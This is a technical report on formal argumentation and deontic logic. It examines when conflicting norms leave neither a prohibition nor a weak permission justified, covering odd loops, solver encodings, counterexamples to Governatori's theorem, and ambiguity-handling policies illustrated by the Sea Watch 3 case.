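The argument for obl(¬x) rests on permw(x), and an argument for obl(¬x) attacks everything that rests on permw(x). It therefore attacks itself and cannot belong to a stable extension. Some member of the extension would then have to attack it, but no other argument does. Both possible guesses fail: if x is not forbidden, the norm forbids it, and if x is forbidden, the norm does not apply and nothing else forbids it. (Under the printed version of clause 1 there would be an extension, but it would contain the prohibition without the permission on which the prohibition rests.)

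No one would draft that norm deliberately, but several sensible-looking norms can have the same effect. Suppose a town has two streets and bans parking on each if parking on the other is permitted. There are two stable extensions, each with parking banned on just one of the streets. Now suppose there are three streets, and the town bans parking on the first if it is permitted on the second, on the second if it is permitted on the third, and on the third if it is permitted on the first. If parking is banned on the first street, there is no reason to ban it on the third. Parking is then permitted on the third street and therefore banned on the second, which removes the reason for banning it on the first. Assuming no ban on the first street also leads to a contradiction, so there is no stable extension.

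The same pattern occurs in answer set programming (ASP), where a programmer writes rules and a solver finds the stable sets of statements that satisfy them, called answer sets. Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* that a loop through an even number of negations produces alternative possible worlds, while a loop through an odd number rules out the worlds in which it is active. Such a loop is harmless if there is an independent reason for its conclusion. Likewise, if a separate norm forbids x outright, the norm permw(x) ⇒ obl(¬x) never applies, and there is a stable extension again.

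An active odd loop anywhere in the rules leaves no stable extensions, even if the other rules concern unrelated matters. Every statement then counts as justified, because a statement is justified if every stable extension contains an argument for it, and this is trivially true when there are no extensions. This is the explosion that the move to defeasible rules was meant to prevent. For example, adding the parking rules for the three streets to the ship example would justify the duty to assist, the duty not to assist and the duty to sail to Oslo.

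The definition should therefore require that at least one stable extension exists. A program should check this first and report a fault in the norms if no stable extension exists. It could then use the grounded extension, which always exists and leaves only the affected conclusions undecided.

Preferred extensions are an alternative to stable extensions. A preferred extension is an admissible set to which no argument can be added without losing admissibility. There is always at least one. Every stable extension is preferred, and in both running theories the preferred and stable extensions coincide. They differ when there is an odd loop. If the self-defeating norm about x is added to the two-norm theory, there are no stable extensions, but there are still two preferred extensions, each containing one of the two conflicting arguments about a. Both leave the prohibition of x undecided, so the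 conflict over a has the same outcome as before.

### Complexity and solvers

Checking a proposed stable extension is quick, but finding one may not be. The standard results for abstract arguments are:

| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Is there a stable extension? | NP-complete |
| Does some stable extension contain this argument? | NP-complete |
| Does every stable extension contain this argument? | coNP-complete |

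NP-complete problems are NP-hard, but every "yes" answer has a short proof, which here is the extension itself. For a coNP-complete problem, every "no" answer has a short proof, which here is an extension that omits the argument.

Norms can produce this difficulty easily, because each unranked conflict works like a switch. Take the logical formula "u or v, and not both". The following rules test whether it can be true:

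```
⇒ obl(u)            ⇒ obl(¬u)
⇒ obl(v)            ⇒ obl(¬v)
obl(u) ⇒ c1         obl(v) ⇒ c1
obl(¬u) ⇒ c2        obl(¬v) ⇒ c2
c1, c2 ⇒ goal
```

Each extension contains either u or ¬u and either v or ¬v, and it contains goal exactly when these literals make the formula true. Any formula made of such clauses translates in the same way, so a fast method for credulous acceptance would also solve the satisfiability problem (SAT), the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Adding the self-defeating norm about x and a rule goal ⇒ obl(¬x) turns this into a question about whether a stable extension exists, because the loop then rules out every extension except those that contain goal.

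The number of arguments can again grow much faster than the number of rules, but a program can guess a set of conclusions instead of building the arguments. To check the guess, it chains the rules, skipping every conclusion that something in the guess attacks, and accepts the guess if this produces exactly the same set. Each check takes polynomial time. Listing all the extensions remains a problem, since twenty independent conflicts produce over a million of them.

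Solvers avoid making such a list. A common method gives each argument a true-or-false variable and requires that an argument be in the extension if and only if none of its attackers is. A SAT solver then looks for an assignment that meets these conditions, and any it finds gives a stable extension. For a credulous query, the program adds the condition that the argument is in. For a sceptical query about a conclusion, it adds the condition that every argument for that conclusion is out. If no assignment meets all the conditions, and at least one stable extension exists, the conclusion is justified. Many of the leading entries in the International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation, which began in 2015, use SAT solvers.

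In ASP, two rules are enough once the program has a list of arguments and attacks:

```
in(X)  :- argument(X), not out(X).
out(X) :- in(Y), attacks(Y, X).
```

The answer sets of this program are the stable extensions. ASP systems commonly offer a "brave" mode, which returns what holds in some answer set, and a "cautious" mode, which returns what holds in all of them. To accept floating conclusions, the programmer adds a rule that derives a conclusion from any accepted argument for it, then runs the cautious mode on conclusions. Running the cautious mode on arguments instead excludes floating conclusions.

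One can also write norms in ASP without constructing arguments, but the treatment of conflict may then change. Gupta and colleagues represent an obligation to do p as a constraint that eliminates every world in which p does not hold. Obligations to do p and to do ¬p would together eliminate every world, unless the programmer provides a way to switch one off. A conflict that gives two stable extensions in Governatori's encoding would give no answer set in theirs.

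## When neither the prohibition nor the permission is justified

In both running theories, neither the prohibition of the conflicted act (p or a) nor its weak permission is justified under the grounded or stable semantics. Governatori proves more generally that if a is a conflicted literal, then neither permw(a) nor permw(¬a) is justified under the grounded semantics or the sceptical reading of the stable semantics. One can add that neither obl(a) nor obl(¬a) is justified. The reasoner therefore cannot conclude that a is forbidden or that it is weakly permitted, an outcome we can call "double silence".

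The theorem as stated is false for some sets of norms, and its proof skips a step. Adding a few conditions makes it true, and those conditions also help to work out why a program has failed to answer.

### What the theorem denies

Weak permission is meant to be the failure of a prohibition. Governatori and Rotolo express this idea as two inferences:

- If obl(¬a) is not justified, the permission of a is justified.
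- If the permission of a is justified, obl(¬a) is not justified.

The second inference is safe under both semantics, as long as an extension exists. An extension that contains permw(a) cannot also contain an argument for obl(¬a), because the two conflict. The theorem is about the first inference, which fails when the prohibition is missing because of an unresolved conflict.

Governatori concludes that approaches based on these semantics cannot properly model all deontic reasoning. This conclusion assumes that the first inference should hold even when norms conflict, which is a separate question from whether it does.

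A corollary concerns free choice. Governatori and Rotolo call a literal weakly facultative if doing it and omitting it are both weakly permitted. By the theorem, a conflicted literal is never weakly facultative. They illustrate the effect with four norms, which look like this if the permissions are weak:

```
⇒ obl(a)        permw(a), permw(¬a) ⇒ obl(c)
⇒ obl(¬a)       ⇒ obl(¬c)
```

One norm requires anyone with a free choice about a to do c, and a lower-ranking norm forbids c. Under Governatori and Rotolo's own definitions, the grounded semantics does not accept obl(¬c) here, although they say it does. The arguments for obl(a) and obl(¬a) are undecided, and both attack the argument for obl(c), so that argument is undecided too. It attacks the argument for obl(¬c), which is therefore also undecided.

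Their result is correct for the stable semantics. One stable extension contains obl(a) and the other contains obl(¬a). Each obligation rules out one of the two weak permissions, so in both extensions the duty to do c fails and obl(¬c) holds. The stable semantics rules out a free choice about a, which the grounded semantics leaves open.

### The version for logic programs

Governatori first proves the result for logic programs, where weak permission has a very direct definition:

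```
permw(X) ← not obl(∼X)
```

The arrow points from the premises on the right to the conclusion on the left, and "not" is negation as failure. A second clause derives perm(X) from obl(X). Two constraints prevent obl(X) from holding together with obl(¬X) or with perm(∼X).

Because of these constraints, a program cannot simply list both obligations as facts, since it would then have no model. Governatori instead writes each norm so that it applies unless the other does:

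```
obl(a)  ← not obl(¬a)
obl(¬a) ← not obl(a)
```

The program can then be tested against a guess that marks each statement as true, false or undefined. The test has four steps:

1. Delete every rule with a premise "not b" where the guess makes b true.
2. In the remaining rules, drop every premise "not b" where the guess makes b false.
3. Replace every other premise "not b" by a constant that is always undefined.
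4. Work out what follows from the resulting rules. The guess passes if the result is the same as the guess.

Three guesses pass for this program. In the first, all six statements about a and ¬a are undefined. In the second, obl(a), perm(a) and permw(a) are true and the corresponding statements about ¬a are false. The third swaps these truth values.

The well-founded model is the passing guess with the fewest true statements, here the first. Stable models are passing guesses that leave nothing undefined, so the other two are stable. The well-founded model contains neither permw(a) nor permw(¬a), and each stable model contains a different one of the two, so neither permission is a sceptical conclusion.

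The clause for permw(a) grants the permission only if "not obl(¬a)" is true. Under the well-founded semantics, failing to derive obl(¬a) is not enough for this; obl(¬a) must be false, which requires every rule for it to fail. Its only rule has the premise "not obl(a)", which is undefined, so obl(¬a) is undefined too, and so is the permission.

The two versions of the theorem agree because of a general correspondence between logic programs and argumentation frameworks. *On the Equivalence between Logic Programming and SETAF* (2024) recounts that a logic program can be translated into an argumentation framework so that its stable models correspond to the stable extensions and its well-founded model to the grounded extension. Undefined statements correspond to undecided arguments.

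The proof for logic programs assumes, "without any loss of generality", that the program contains only the rules about a. This loses some generality, because the definition of a conflicted program only requires it to contain the two conflicting rules. If the program also contains the fact obl(a), then obl(a) is true, the rule for obl(¬a) fails, and permw(a) is true in the well-founded model and in the only stable model. A fact has no "unless" clause, so it acts like a norm that outranks both conflicting norms.

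### The gap in the proof

The proof for argumentation theories uses four arguments, the weak-permission arguments for a and ¬a and the arguments that the conflicting norms give for obl(a) and obl(¬a). The argument for obl(¬a) attacks permw(a), and the argument for obl(a) attacks permw(¬a). Since both weak permissions have attackers, Governatori infers that neither is in the grounded extension. Governatori and Rotolo repeat this proof in 2025.

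An attacked argument can still be in the grounded extension, because other arguments may defend it. In the ranked two-norm theory, for example, permw(a) is in the grounded extension even though obl(¬a) attacks it.

The inference happens to be valid for unranked norms under the printed definition of attack. Under that definition, when an argument attacks a plain literal, an obligation, or a strong permission, the attacked subargument attacks it back. An argument without attackers can therefore attack only bare weak permissions. These attack nothing, so attacking them defends no argument, and the grounded extension is the set of arguments without attackers.

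This is no longer true under the corrected clause 1, because an unattacked prohibition can defeat a longer argument and so defend whatever that argument attacks.

The half of the proof about stable extensions has a similar problem. Governatori infers from the attacks among the four arguments that there are at least two extensions, one for each side. But other arguments in the theory can prevent one of these extensions from existing. In the earlier chain where obl(q) leads to obl(r), which leads to obl(¬q), the definition makes q a conflicted literal, because there are norms for both obl(q) and obl(¬q) and an argument for every premise. Yet the only stable extension accepts obl(q), so permw(q) is justified. This counterexample also works under the printed definition.

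### A sound argument

The theorem holds for the grounded semantics under two conditions:

- The grounded extension contains an argument for every premise of both norms.
- No argument for an obligation or strong permission about a outranks either norm's argument.

The second condition covers more than the relative rank of the two norms, because a high-ranking permission can also settle a conflict between two equally ranked obligations.

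The argument below and the two counterexamples after it are this report's own calculations. They use inherited attacks, meaning that an attack on a subargument also attacks the whole argument. Let N1 be the argument for obl(a) from one norm, and N2 the argument for obl(¬a) from the other.

1. An accepted argument can attack N1 or N2 only at its conclusion. Their premises are accepted, and accepted arguments do not attack each other.
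2. An accepted attacker of N2 must therefore conclude obl(a) or perm(a), and an accepted attacker of N1 must conclude obl(¬a) or perm(¬a).
3. Suppose the grounded extension contains arguments with any of these four conclusions. Take one that the algorithm accepts in the earliest round, and suppose it concludes obl(a) or perm(a). N2 attacks it, so the algorithm must already have accepted an attacker of N2. By step 2, that attacker also has one of the four conclusions, so the argument we took was not among the earliest. The same reasoning, with N1 in place of N2, excludes obl(¬a) and perm(¬a).
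4. The grounded extension therefore contains no obligation or strong permission about a. Nothing in it attacks N2, which attacks permw(a), or N1, which attacks permw(¬a). So it contains neither weak permission.

For the stable semantics, we also need one extension for each side. Adding N1 to the grounded extension gives an admissible set, because N1 attacks every argument that attacks its conclusion, and the grounded extension defends its premises against any attack. The same is true of N2. Each of these sets is contained in some preferred extension, so sceptical reasoning with preferred extensions always gives a double silence under the two conditions.

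However, the sets may not be part of any stable extension. A third condition guarantees that they are, namely that no chain of attacks returns to its starting point after an odd number of steps. *Omission-based Abstraction for Answer Set Programs* (2020) cites the well-known result that a logic program without an odd loop always has an answer set. With finitely many arguments, one can set aside N1, the grounded extension and everything they attack, and apply this result to the remaining arguments. The answer set, together with N1 and the grounded extension, forms a stable extension that contains obl(a). Starting from N2 instead gives one that contains obl(¬a).

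### When a premise is defeated

The first counterexample violates the condition that the premises be accepted:

```
⇒ obl(¬x)      permw(x) ⇒ obl(c)      ⇒ obl(¬c)
```

Let x be smoking in a station and c be putting out ashtrays. The first norm forbids smoking. The second requires the station operator to put out ashtrays if smoking is permitted. The third forbids putting out ashtrays, perhaps because of fire regulations.

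The definition makes c a conflicted literal because it requires only that each premise has an argument, and there is a weak-permission argument for every literal, including permw(x). Few people would see a conflict here, though, because the duty to put out ashtrays depends on a permission to smoke, and smoking is forbidden.

The grounded extension is easy to compute:

1. Nothing attacks the argument for obl(¬x), so the algorithm accepts it.
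2. This argument attacks permw(x) and therefore also the argument for obl(c). The algorithm rejects both, along with the argument for perm(c) that extends the second.
3. Nothing else attacks obl(¬c) or permw(¬c), so the algorithm accepts both.

All the arguments are now decided, so this is also the only stable extension. The operator must not put out ashtrays and is weakly permitted not to. Under the unqualified theorem, permw(¬c) could not be justified.

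If the printed version of clause 1 is used instead, the ban on smoking does not affect the duty to put out ashtrays. The two norms about ashtrays then conflict on equal terms and the theorem holds, but only because the program treats a norm as applicable even after rejecting the norm's premise.

Governatori and Rotolo require justified premises later in the workshop version of their paper, but only in the definition of conflict for their own semantics. They do not change the theorem about grounded and stable semantics.

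A premise can also be undecided. In the six-rule theory, obl(q) depends on obl(p), which is itself undecided, and still neither the prohibition nor the permission concerning q is justified. So the two conditions are sufficient for this outcome but not necessary.

### When a loop removes one side

The second counterexample satisfies both conditions but contains an odd loop. It adds one norm to the two-norm theory:

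```
⇒ obl(a)      ⇒ obl(¬a)      obl(a), permw(x) ⇒ obl(¬x)
```

Let a be assisting a vessel in distress and x be fishing. The new norm forbids a ship from fishing if it must assist and fishing is not already forbidden. A cautious drafter could easily write such a norm to avoid duplicating existing bans.

In an extension that contains obl(a), the new norm's first premise holds, so the norm reduces to permw(x) ⇒ obl(¬x), the self-defeating norm from the discussion of missing stable extensions. The argument for obl(¬x) again attacks itself, so a stable extension must contain another argument that attacks it. Only the arguments for obl(¬a) and perm(¬a) attack it, and neither can belong to an extension that contains obl(a).

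An extension with obl(¬a) does not have this problem. It defeats the new norm's first premise, so the norm does not apply and fishing is weakly permitted. This is the only stable extension, so obl(¬a), perm(¬a) and permw(¬a) are all justified. Under the stable semantics, the ship is therefore forbidden to assist because of a badly drafted norm about fishing.

The same thing happens in the logic-program version. Substituting the definition of permw(x) into the new norm gives:

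```
obl(¬x) ← obl(a), not obl(¬x)
```

*Computing Stable Models of Normal Logic Programs Without Grounding* (2017) explains that, for a rule of this form, every stable model must either establish the conclusion through some other rule or make one of the remaining premises fail. No other rule gives obl(¬x), so obl(a) must fail. The norm was meant to regulate fishing, but it works as a constraint that rules out the duty to assist.

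Such constraints can remove stable models but never add any. *DES*, which presents a challenge problem for systems of this kind, gives a similar example in which a constraint removes one of two stable models. Removing a model can change the sceptical conclusions, because a conclusion that held in only some models may hold in all the remaining ones.

Under the other semantics, neither the prohibition on assisting nor its permission is justified, as before. The grounded semantics leaves both obligations undecided. One preferred extension contains obl(a) and the other contains obl(¬a), and the first leaves the ban on fishing undecided. Removing permw(x) from the new norm restores the missing stable extension. With that change, a ship that must assist must not fish, whether or not another norm already forbids fishing.

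### The exact conditions

The theorem starts from two conflicting norms, but we can state exactly when neither the prohibition nor the permission is justified without mentioning a conflict. Only arguments for the prohibition, obl(¬a), can attack the permission, permw(a), so whether either is justified depends on the status of those arguments.

Under the grounded semantics there are three cases:

- If an argument for obl(¬a) is accepted, a is forbidden.
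- If every argument for obl(¬a) is rejected, or there are none, a is weakly permitted.
- If none is accepted and at least one is undecided, there is a double silence about a.

A stable extension contains every argument that it does not attack. Each one therefore contains either permw(a) or an argument for obl(¬a), but never both. If at least one stable extension exists, there is a double silence about a exactly when some stable extensions contain an argument for obl(¬a) and others do not.

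By these tests, there can also be a double silence about an act on which no norms conflict. In the ship example, the duty to keep clear depends on the disputed permw(¬assistance), so there is a double silence about staying in the area as well as about assisting and not assisting. The theorem does not cover staying in the area, because no norm forbids keeping clear, so keepClear is not a conflicted literal.

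Every stable extension contains the grounded extension, so whatever is justified under the grounded semantics is also justified under the stable semantics. Therefore, if neither the prohibition nor the permission is justified under the stable semantics, neither is justified under the grounded semantics. The converse is false, because the duty to report, which follows from either side of a conflict, is justified only under the stable semantics.

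### Diagnosing a double silence

If a program returns neither obl(¬a) nor permw(a), the following checks should reveal the reason:

1. Check that an attack on a weak permission also counts against every argument built on it. If it doesn't, the program may report conflicts that do not exist.
2. List the norms that conclude obl(¬a). If none of them has an argument for all its premises, a should be weakly permitted, and the program has a fault.
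3. Compute the grounded extension. If it contains obl(¬a) or permw(a), there is no double silence under either semantics.
4. Otherwise, take an undecided argument for obl(¬a) and list its undecided attackers, then their undecided attackers, and so on. There is always at least one, since an argument whose attackers have all been rejected would be accepted. With finitely many arguments, the search must eventually return to one already on the list, which reveals a loop of attacks.
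5. Look at the norms in that loop. Check that they really conflict, and that the encoding has not left out a priority or an exception that the law supplies.
6. Check that a stable extension exists. If none does, look for an odd loop and correct the norms before relying on any sceptical stable conclusion.
7. See whether the stable extensions agree about obl(¬a). If they disagree, there is a double silence under both semantics.
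8. If they agree, compute the preferred extensions as well. If those disagree, an odd loop has removed one side of the conflict. The stable answer is then probably a result of faulty drafting.

Step 4 will always find a loop because finite frameworks without loops of attacks have a single complete extension that accepts or rejects every argument. *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation* (2020), citing Dung, notes that some frameworks have this property. The loop may be some distance from the act in question. For the duty to keep clear, the search leads first to the argument for assisting, then to the decree, and then back to the argument for assisting. The crew's lawyers would therefore need to settle the conflict between those two norms rather than look for more norms about keeping clear.

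The table lists which of obl(¬a) and permw(a) is justified in each situation. It assumes that each side has at most one norm, that premises are accepted unless otherwise noted, and that at least one stable extension exists except in the last row.

| Situation | Grounded | Sceptical stable |
|---|---|---|
| No norm supports obl(¬a) | permw(a) | permw(a) |
| A norm supports obl(¬a), but its conditions do not hold | permw(a) | permw(a) |
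| Conflict in which the duty to do a ranks higher | permw(a) | permw(a) |
| Conflict in which the prohibition ranks higher | obl(¬a) | obl(¬a) |
| Unranked conflict, no odd loop | neither | neither |
| Unranked conflict, odd loop removes every extension with obl(a) | neither | obl(¬a) |
| Unranked norms, a premise of the prohibition is defeated | permw(a) | permw(a) |
| Unranked norms, a premise of the duty to do a is defeated | obl(¬a) | obl(¬a) |
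| No stable extension | depends on the other norms | both, trivially, unless the definition requires an extension |

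## Deciding whether an unresolved conflict should yield a permission

When the grounded and stable semantics justify neither a prohibition nor the corresponding permission, this is a failure only if the permission ought to follow from the conflict. Someone who thinks that an unresolved conflict settles nothing can regard this result as correct.

### Arguments for and against

The simplest argument for the permission is that the prohibition was not established. A person should not be punished under a prohibition that nobody can establish, and someone whom no prohibition binds seems free to act. A more practical argument is that other norms may depend on whether the act is permitted. If the doubt spreads to all of them, one badly drafted pair of norms could leave much of a statute without a clear effect.

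The main argument against deriving a permission from an unresolved conflict is that two authorities have each regulated the act, and neither left it free. In the Sea Watch 3 example, maritime law rules out staying away and the decree rules out helping, so saying that the crew may do either misstates both norms. If a court ranked one norm above the other, the crew would have only one of the two permissions, so no such ruling could give them both.

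The point about punishment also gives only weak support for inferring a permission. A court that cannot establish a prohibition cannot punish anyone for breaking it, whether or not it declares the act permitted. Beyond that, the permission matters only when other norms refer to it, and those norms may impose burdens. If the crew are permitted not to assist, they have a duty to keep clear, which they break by staying. Inferring the permission therefore exposes them to punishment, which the principle is meant to prevent.

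### Governatori and Mullins on conflicting norms

Governatori and Mullins (2019), in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, defend the permission. They consider a norm that requires a, a norm that forbids a, and a third norm under which X follows if a is permitted. They see three options:

1. Both a and ¬a are permitted.
2. Neither is permitted, so the person acts illegally whatever they do.
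3. The law has a gap, and there is no answer.

They recommend the first because they argue that each norm derogates from the other, or makes an exception to it. Nobody could lawfully fulfil an obligation to do a if a were impermissible, so the norm requiring a also lifts the ban on a. By the same reasoning, the ban lifts the requirement. They reject the second because they assume that a legal system is consistent and has principles for resolving conflicts. They reject the third because a judge has to decide whether X holds.

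The argument about judges shows that a judge must reach a decision, but not that the decision must favour the permission. The judge could rank the two norms, or could hold that nobody has shown that a is permitted and that X therefore does not follow. A program that advises a ship's crew does not have to decide and can report the conflict instead.

Another of their cases also makes the second option harder to dismiss than they suggest. A company planned to use two ships, the Super Servant 1 and the Super Servant 2, for two contracts. The Super Servant 2 sank, and the other ship could not do both jobs. The company gave up one contract, and the court held that it had broken that contract and owed damages. Governatori and Mullins conclude that both obligations remained in force, so the company would have been in breach whichever contract it performed. They treat this case differently because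 the conflict is indirect. The company could have performed either contract on its own, and the obligations clashed only because it had one ship left.

Governatori and Mullins also do not infer a permission from every indirect conflict. Suppose that campers in a forest must not light any fire, and park rangers must light theirs with a gas burner. The ban on fires implies a ban on gas burners, so the norms conflict for a ranger who is camping. They do not think it follows that the ranger may leave the burner unlit. If a modeller simplified the two norms to obl(burner) and obl(¬burner), the conflict would become direct, and Governatori and Mullins's recommendation would grant that permission.

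They also give an example, set in Italian tax law, of a norm that depends on weak permission:

- Section 1 requires anyone who lives in Italy for more than 183 consecutive days in a twelve-month period to pay Italian tax on their worldwide income.
- Section 2 exempts citizens of countries that have a tax treaty with Italy, if they keep their fiscal residence there.
- Section 3 applies to people who are exempt for some other reason and choose not to pay. They must declare where they do pay.

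Section 3 excludes the explicit exemption, so it covers people who are permitted not to pay only because Section 1 does not apply to them. This shows that a drafter may have good reason to attach a duty to a weak permission. But the permission here arises because the conditions of Section 1 do not hold, which is one of the undisputed cases, so the example is not evidence that a conflict should also yield a permission.

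### Ambiguity blocking and ambiguity propagation

A literal is ambiguous if one chain of reasoning supports it, another supports its opposite, and no ranking decides between them. One common policy, ambiguity blocking, is to treat both conclusions as having failed and reason from that failure. The other, ambiguity propagation, is to treat whatever depends on a disputed conclusion as disputed too.

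The grounded semantics propagates ambiguity, whereas the standard policy in Defeasible Logic is to block it. Defeasible Logic is a family of rule-based systems that define both when a conclusion is provable and when it is refuted, meaning that the system can show there is no proof. *A flexible framework for defeasible logics* points out that propagation yields fewer conclusions, so it may be preferable when a wrong conclusion would have serious consequences. When norms conflict, a wrong conclusion may assign someone a duty they do not have.

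The sanction puzzle from the introduction shows the difference:

```
norm 1:  A ⇒ obl(C)              sanction S1 for not doing C
norm 2:  B ⇒ obl(¬C)             sanction S2 for doing C
norm 3:  C is permitted ⇒ obl(D)  sanction S3 for not doing D
```

A and B hold, and the person does neither C nor D. S2 cannot apply because the person does not do C. S1 requires an established obligation to do C, which neither policy provides, so only S3 remains.

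Under blocking, the prohibition of C fails, so C is weakly permitted. Norm 3 then requires D, and the person incurs S3. Under propagation, the permission is as doubtful as the prohibition, so the reasoner can neither establish the duty to do D nor impose S3. Replacing "permitted" with "not forbidden" in norm 3 does not change these results, since weak permission is defined as the absence of a prohibition.

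If norm 3 requires an explicit permission, S3 does not apply under either policy. Only norm 1 could provide a strong permission, since whoever must do C may do C, but norm 1 is itself in dispute. The policies still differ slightly, because the reasoner can conclude under blocking, but not under propagation, that the person was free not to do D.

The table compares these results with what would follow if a court ranked the norms. In the table, an obligation to do C counts as an explicit permission to do it.

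| | Norm 3 says "permitted" or "not forbidden" | Norm 3 says "explicitly permitted" |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | S3 | no sanction |
| Propagation | no sanction established | no sanction established |
| Norm 1 prevails | S1 and S3 | S1 and S3 |
| Norm 2 prevails | no sanction | no sanction |

Under blocking, the person can incur S3 alone, although neither ranking would give that result. One can defend it by saying that two equal and opposite norms cancel out, leaving the person free to do C and obliged to do D. If instead one of the norms binds and we do not know which, S3 alone is certainly wrong. The choice between the policies therefore depends largely on how one understands an unresolved conflict.

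Governatori and Mullins's derogation argument would change the right-hand column. If norm 1 explicitly lifts the ban on C even while the two norms are in conflict, then C has an explicit permission and S3 applies under that wording too. They ask whether a norm that requires a strong permission applies in such a case, but do not answer the question.

### Did the Sea Watch 3 have to keep clear?

In the ship example, the crew alerted the authorities but stayed and eventually helped. Whether they broke the duty to keep clear depends on the policy and on the wording of its condition:

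| The ship must keep clear if | Blocking | Propagation |
|---|---|---|
| it is weakly permitted not to assist | the crew broke the duty | undecided |
| a norm permits it not to assist | the crew were free to stay | undecided |
| it is not obliged to assist | the crew broke the duty | undecided |

Governatori says that if no permission follows from the conflict, the ship is not required to leave and does not contravene the norms. But under ambiguity propagation, one can conclude only that nobody has established a requirement to leave. Concluding that the ship is "not required" to leave treats a disputed duty as a failed one, which is ambiguity blocking. A court might take that step at the end of a case by giving the crew the benefit of the doubt, but it would need a separate rule to do so.

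The third wording, his proposed alternative, has the same problem, because "not obliged to assist" is exactly the condition for weak permission not to assist. This wording triggers the duty to keep clear only if the reasoner uses ambiguity blocking to evaluate that condition. If the drafter meant that some norm exempts the ship, the second row applies instead.

A program that blocks ambiguity would present keeping clear as an established duty here. If a court later holds that the duty to assist prevailed, a crew who followed that advice will have abandoned people they had to rescue. If the court holds that the decree prevailed, a crew who stayed to help will have broken two norms. Neither policy removes the risk, but propagating ambiguity avoids presenting an unresolved duty as settled.

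### Why criminal law may need both policies

Governatori and Rotolo (2023), in *Deontic Ambiguities in Legal Reasoning*, argue that a legal system sometimes needs both policies, even in a single case. Their main argument concerns the principle of legality in criminal law. One part of the principle is that only the law can create offences and courts must read them strictly. Whatever the criminal law does not prohibit is therefore permitted, which supports weak permission. Another part is that courts should resolve doubts in favour of the accused. The two parts conflict when a permission is a condition for punishment.

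They illustrate this with a different version of the Sea Watch case. The duty to rescue still conflicts with the ban, but the third norm now concerns officials. If the ship is permitted not to rescue, an official who forces it to rescue commits an offence and goes to prison. Under blocking, the conflict permits the ship not to rescue, so the official is guilty. The official would go to prison only because two norms about the ship conflict, even though one of them requires the rescue that the official enforced.

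Governatori and Rotolo call a weak permission *afflictive* if adding it to the system makes a sanction derivable through some norm, and the sanction is no longer derivable once that norm is removed. They hold that a weak permission must follow from the failure of a prohibition unless it is afflictive, in which case it must not. In criminal law, someone in the sanction puzzle would therefore not incur S3.

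Taken literally, the definition has the strange effect that the duty to do D binds only the people who obey it. A sanction is derivable only if the person has violated that duty. For someone who does D, the permission of C leads to no sanction, so it is not afflictive. The permission therefore holds, and D is obligatory. For someone who fails to do D, the permission is afflictive, so it does not hold, and D is not obligatory. The definition also removes an afflictive permission completely, even if that permission protects someone else. For example, a permission not to rescue may harm the official and help the crew. It would be better to keep the permission and decide separately which norms may rely on it.

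### Guilt and compensation

Their other example, which Governatori and Maher (2017), in *Annotated Defeasible Logic*, had already used, concerns evidence rather than conflicting norms. Two equally reliable pieces of evidence point in opposite directions about whether a defendant was responsible:

```
evidence1 ⇒ responsible         evidence2 ⇒ ¬responsible
responsible ⇒ guilty            ⇒ ¬guilty
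¬guilty ⇒ compensation          ⇒ ¬compensation
```

In the second and third lines, the rule on the left outranks the one on the right. The rule ⇒ ¬guilty is the presumption of innocence. Under the last line, people who were wrongly accused receive compensation, and by default nobody else does.

Under blocking, the claim that the defendant was responsible fails, the presumption of innocence applies, and the defendant gets compensation. That seems too generous, because nobody has shown that the accusation was wrong. Under propagation, the doubt about responsibility spreads to guilt and then to compensation, so the court cannot decide whether to pay. Neither policy leads to a conviction, but both handle compensation unsatisfactorily.

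The proposed solution uses both ambiguity blocking and ambiguity propagation. Compensation should require ¬guilty to be provable under propagation, a standard that Governatori and Maher treat as the counterpart of proof beyond reasonable doubt. The evidence is evenly balanced, so this condition fails. The court then blocks the ambiguity when it decides on compensation, and the default of no compensation applies. The presumption of innocence still gives a verdict of not guilty under blocking.

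Governatori and Maher also show that the same condition may need different standards in different proceedings. A injures B and claims self-defence. It is unclear whether B had threatened A, but A was much stronger than B, which is a reason to think the injury was unjustified. In their account, a credible argument that the injury was unjustified is enough for civil liability. Criminal liability requires that argument to survive the opposing one, and here it does not. A is therefore liable in a civil case but not in a criminal one.

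### Labels on the premises of a rule

To combine the policies, Governatori and Rotolo adapt the annotated logic of Governatori and Maher to obligations and permissions. Any premise of a rule can carry a label that fixes the standard of proof it must meet:

| Label | Standard of proof |
|---|---|
| Δ | facts and exceptionless rules only |
| δ | defeasible proof that propagates ambiguity |
| ∂ | defeasible proof that blocks ambiguity |
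| σ | a credible case, ignoring unresolved conflicts |

A plus sign means that the premise is provable to that standard, and a minus sign that it is refuted. A premise without a label must meet whatever standard the reasoner is applying to the rule's conclusion. The norm about officials becomes:

```
forceRescue, +δ perm(¬rescue) ⇒ offence
```

The conflict between the two norms about rescue no longer makes the official guilty. If there is a storm, and a further norm ranked above the duty to rescue permits ships not to rescue in storms, the permission is provable under propagation and the official has committed an offence. The label belongs to the rule, so it does not matter whether anyone has already broken the duty.

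The printed definition of propagation lets an applicable rule defeat any opposing rule that is not stronger than it. Two conflicting norms of equal strength would then defeat each other, and the logic would derive both obl(rescue) and obl(¬rescue). A rule should defeat only weaker opposing rules, as it does in the definition for blocking.

Second, using a lenient label in a later rule does not relax a strict label earlier in the chain. Governatori and Rotolo add a rule that an offence by a minor is not punishable, with the premise +∂ offence. They say that blocking is enough to derive the offence here, since the rule helps the accused. But the only rule for offence requires +δ perm(¬rescue), so without a storm no offence can be derived under either standard. To get the intended result, the modeller would need a second rule that derives an offence, for this purpose only, from +∂ perm(¬rescue).

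Third, a minus sign reverses which standards are demanding. A disputed obligation easily fails a strict standard, so −δ obl(assistance) holds in the ship example once the definition is corrected. A modeller who wrote "not obliged to assist" as −δ obl(assistance), expecting propagation to be cautious, would trigger the duty to keep clear. Using −σ prevents this because it requires that there be no credible case for the obligation.

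### How far the legal examples go

The examples are good evidence that different rules need different standards of proof. The strongest comes from the real Sea Watch litigation. Italian law prohibits an arrest when it "appears" that the person acted to fulfil a duty. The prosecutor argued that this could not have been apparent, since the judge had needed ten pages to establish it. According to the translation in Canestrini Lex's *Carola Rackete's arrest was unlawful* (2020), the Court of Cassation replied that the justification did not have to be evident, only probable. The word "appears" therefore set the standard of proof for one of the norm's conditions, much as a label does.

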